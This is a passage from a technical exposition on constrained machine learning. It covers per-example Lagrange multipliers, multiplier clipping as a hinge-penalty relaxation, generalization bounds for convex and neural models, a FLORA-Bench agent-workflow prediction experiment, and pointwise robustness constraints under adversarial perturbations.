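Boero and colleagues define the multiplier $\nu(x,y)$ of a data point as its weight divided by its probability density. If a group of inputs makes up 1% of the data and has a total weight of 0.2, its multiplier is 20. Data with a large multiplier therefore strongly affect the solution but rarely appear in a sample. In the earlier example, a point with zero probability has positive weight, so its multiplier is infinite. In a sample of $N$ points, the multiplier of the smallest observation, $x_{\min}$, is $2N(1-x_{\min})$, which is almost two million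 when $N$ is one million.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that the optimal multiplier is at most $\nu_{\max}$ everywhere. With $\zeta_0$ and $\zeta$ for the sampling errors of the objective and the constraint loss, the true and empirical dual values then satisfy, with high probability,

$$\big|D^\star - \hat D^\star\big| \;\le\; 2\zeta_0 + \nu_{\max}\,\zeta.$$

Even without the assumption, $\hat D^\star$ can't exceed $D^\star$ by more than $\zeta_0$, because the constraints on the sample are a subset of the true constraints, so their multipliers are also allowed in the true dual problem. The other half of the bound comes from giving each training example its optimal multiplier from the true dual problem. The sample average of the weighted violations is then close to its expectation, but only if no example's multiplier is too large. With both sampling errors at 0.01 and $\nu_{\max} = 20$, the bound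 is 0.22.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example, the multiplier is infinite for both distributions, yet with uniform $x$ the error shrinks faster than sampling errors usually do. Without a bounded multiplier, the guarantee doesn't apply, and how the error behaves depends on the distribution.

### Clipping the multipliers

When the optimal multipliers are too large, one can simply forbid them to exceed $\nu_{\max}$. In training, this takes one extra operation, which resets any multiplier above the cap to the cap. Boero and colleagues prove that the clipped dual problem is the dual of a relaxed problem, in which each data point may exceed the limit by its own slack $u(x,y)$ at a price:

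$$\min_{\theta,\,u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_0(f_\theta(x),y)\big] + \nu_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\big[|u(x,y)|\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(f_\theta(x),y) \le c + u(x,y).$$

In the Lagrangian, the slack $u$ at a data point with multiplier $\nu$ contributes $\nu_{\max}|u| - \nu u$. If $\nu$ is at most $\nu_{\max}$, the minimum of this term is zero, attained at $u = 0$. If $\nu$ is larger, increasing $u$ makes the Lagrangian arbitrarily negative, so such a multiplier cannot maximize the dual. Only data points whose multiplier reaches $\nu_{\max}$ can have a positive slack, so the relaxation tends to be sparse.

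The relaxed problem also has a familiar form. The cheapest slack at any data point is exactly the excess over the limit, so the problem amounts to minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_0(f_\theta(x),y)\big] + \nu_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y) - c\big]_+\Big].$$

This is a penalty with a fixed weight, the approach that constrained learning was meant to replace. Unlike the usual penalty, it ignores losses below the limit, so a low loss on easy examples can't compensate for a violation elsewhere. Hounie and colleagues point out that support vector machines, a classical type of classifier, have long used such a penalty to tolerate some misclassified training points.

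In the example with one unknown, clipping has these effects:

| Cap $\nu_{\max}$ | Uniform $x$: $\theta$ | Constraint violated | Small $x$ very rare: $\theta$ | Constraint violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.28 | 8% |
| 198 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.17 | 0.8% |
| 1,998 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.12 | 0.09% |

The clipped problem is learnable at the same rate for both distributions, but its solution is much further from the original solution, $\theta = 0$, when small $x$ are rare. With clipping, the difficulty lies in the difference between the two problems instead of in the sampling error. A high cap also requires many samples. For a cap of 198 to add at most 0.1 to the error bound, $\zeta$ must be at most 0.0005, which takes about ten million samples even for the simplest class and a loss between 0 and 1.

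Limits that can't be met, such as one on the loss at a mislabelled image, have to be relaxed. In *Feasible Learning*, Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025) train networks with a limit on the loss at every training example and no other objective. They warn that the multiplier of an impossible limit grows without bound and can destabilize training, so they penalize the square of the slack instead of its size. At the optimum, each slack is then proportional to its multiplier, so every constraint with a positive multiplier is relaxed a little. Clipping the multipliers leaves most constraints intact and relaxes a few by a lot, which seems better suited to a dataset with a few wrong labels.

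### Guarantees for the trained model

Boero and colleagues have strong results for convex problems. They assume a convex class of predictors, such as linear ones, a convex constraint loss and a strongly convex objective. If the optimal multiplier is at most $\nu_{\max}$, the expected loss of the constrained ERM solution is within $3\zeta_0 + \nu_{\max}\zeta$ of $P^\star$. The solution violates the constraint with probability at most $\zeta_I$, the sampling error for the share of data points that violate it. Solving the empirical dual problem gives the same predictor.

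The guarantee on violations covers only how often they occur, not how large they are, so the few that remain could still be severe. One can check the frequency directly on fresh data. If a trained model meets the limit on all 10,000 new examples, the violation rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence.

Neural networks do not form a convex class, so Theorem 4 adds an error term for the duality gap. If networks approximate the convex hull to within $\alpha$ at almost every input, this error is at most $M\alpha$ times one plus the average multiplier from a problem with slightly tighter limits. With $M\alpha = 0.01$ and an average multiplier of 2, the bound is 0.03, however much data there is. The theorem applies to constrained ERM, which nobody knows how to solve exactly for a large network.

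Proposition 3 covers the dual method that one would actually use. According to it, at least one minimizer of the empirical Lagrangian satisfies all the constraints on the sample. The bound on that minimizer's objective replaces the duality-gap error with the slackness term, if that is larger:

$$\Delta_{\text{slack}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nu_n\big(c - \ell(f_\theta(x_n),y_n)\big).$$

In a convex problem, this term is zero because only constraints that hold with equality have positive multipliers. A network's loss may be well below a limit whose multiplier is positive. Suppose 50 of 1,000 examples have multipliers of 4 and losses 0.1 below the limit, while the other multipliers are zero. The term is then 0.02. The theory doesn't bound this term in advance, but it can be calculated after training.

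However, the existence claim is false in general, for the same reason as with several average constraints. Two networks can each exceed the limit at one data point and stay below it by the same amount at another. The violation and the slack cancel in the Lagrangian, so both networks can minimize it at the optimal multipliers. The proof of Proposition 3 is wrong because it sets the slack to zero, which rules out this cancellation. In practice, one should check the trained network's constraints as well as its slackness term.

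### Predicting whether agent workflows succeed

Boero and colleagues tested the method on a prediction task from FLORA-Bench, a benchmark about workflows in which several language-model agents with different roles pass work to one another. Given a workflow and a coding problem, a network predicts whether the workflow will solve the problem. The problems come from two collections, MBPP and HumanEval, and HumanEval supplies far fewer of the training examples. The network was trained to minimize the average cross-entropy, with a constraint that limited the cross-entropy on every example.

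As the theory predicts, the HumanEval examples ended up with larger multipliers. Without clipping, almost all test losses stayed below 1.5, whereas ordinary training left a longer tail of large losses. At a loss of 1.5, the model still gives the correct answer a probability of only 22%, so the constraint mainly prevented confident mistakes.

With multipliers clipped at 1, the results changed as follows relative to ordinary training:

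| Test problems | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −11.2% | +10.0% |
| MBPP | +41.1% | −0.7% |

These are relative changes, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 77% would count as 10%. The loss on MBPP rose by much more than accuracy fell, probably because the network became less confident in predictions that were still correct. The trade is worthwhile if only the predicted answer matters, but not for a user who relies on the probabilities.

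Because the objective and the constraint use the same loss, each example is weighted by one plus its multiplier. With multipliers clipped at 1, no example can count more than twice as much as another. The improvement on HumanEval therefore came from fairly mild reweighting, and giving all HumanEval examples extra weight might have achieved much of it. The experiment compares the pointwise methods only with ordinary training, so it can't show whether a separate limit for each example works better than one average limit for each collection.

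### Perturbations and data points

Robust training has both kinds of constraint. In the epigraph form, the loss must stay below a bound $t(x,y)$ for almost every combination of labelled input and perturbation.

For any training image, one can compute the loss at any allowed perturbation and follow its gradient to a worse one, so the perturbations are not limited to a sample. In high dimension, following the gradient can work far better than sampling at random. For the earlier loss $1 - \|\delta\|^2$ on the unit ball in 3,072 dimensions, the worst of a million uniformly random perturbations typically has a loss of about 0.009, while gradient ascent leads directly to the maximum loss of 1. Finding damaging perturbations is thus a problem of computation, and the 2026 theory does not help with it.

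That theory concerns the data points, since nobody can generate new correctly labelled photographs at will. Even there, it makes little difference to ordinary adversarial training. The derivation of the perturbation distribution set the total weight on the perturbations of each labelled input equal to that input's probability density. In Boero and colleagues' terms, every data point has a multiplier of 1, so their condition holds automatically. The multiplier is 1 because $t(x,y)$ can be as large as necessary at a difficult image and the objective counts only its average.

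The situation changes if every image has to be robust, with one limit $c$ in place of the separate bounds:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y) \le c \;\text{ for almost every } (x,y).$$

If the constraint must hold at every data point, a few unusual images near the border between two classes could determine the whole solution and have very large multipliers. The 2026 results would apply to this problem if the robust loss converges uniformly, which is doubtful for large networks. Clipping would probably be necessary too. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some allowed perturbations change an image so much that it no longer matches its label. No sensible classifier can meet a strict limit on those images.
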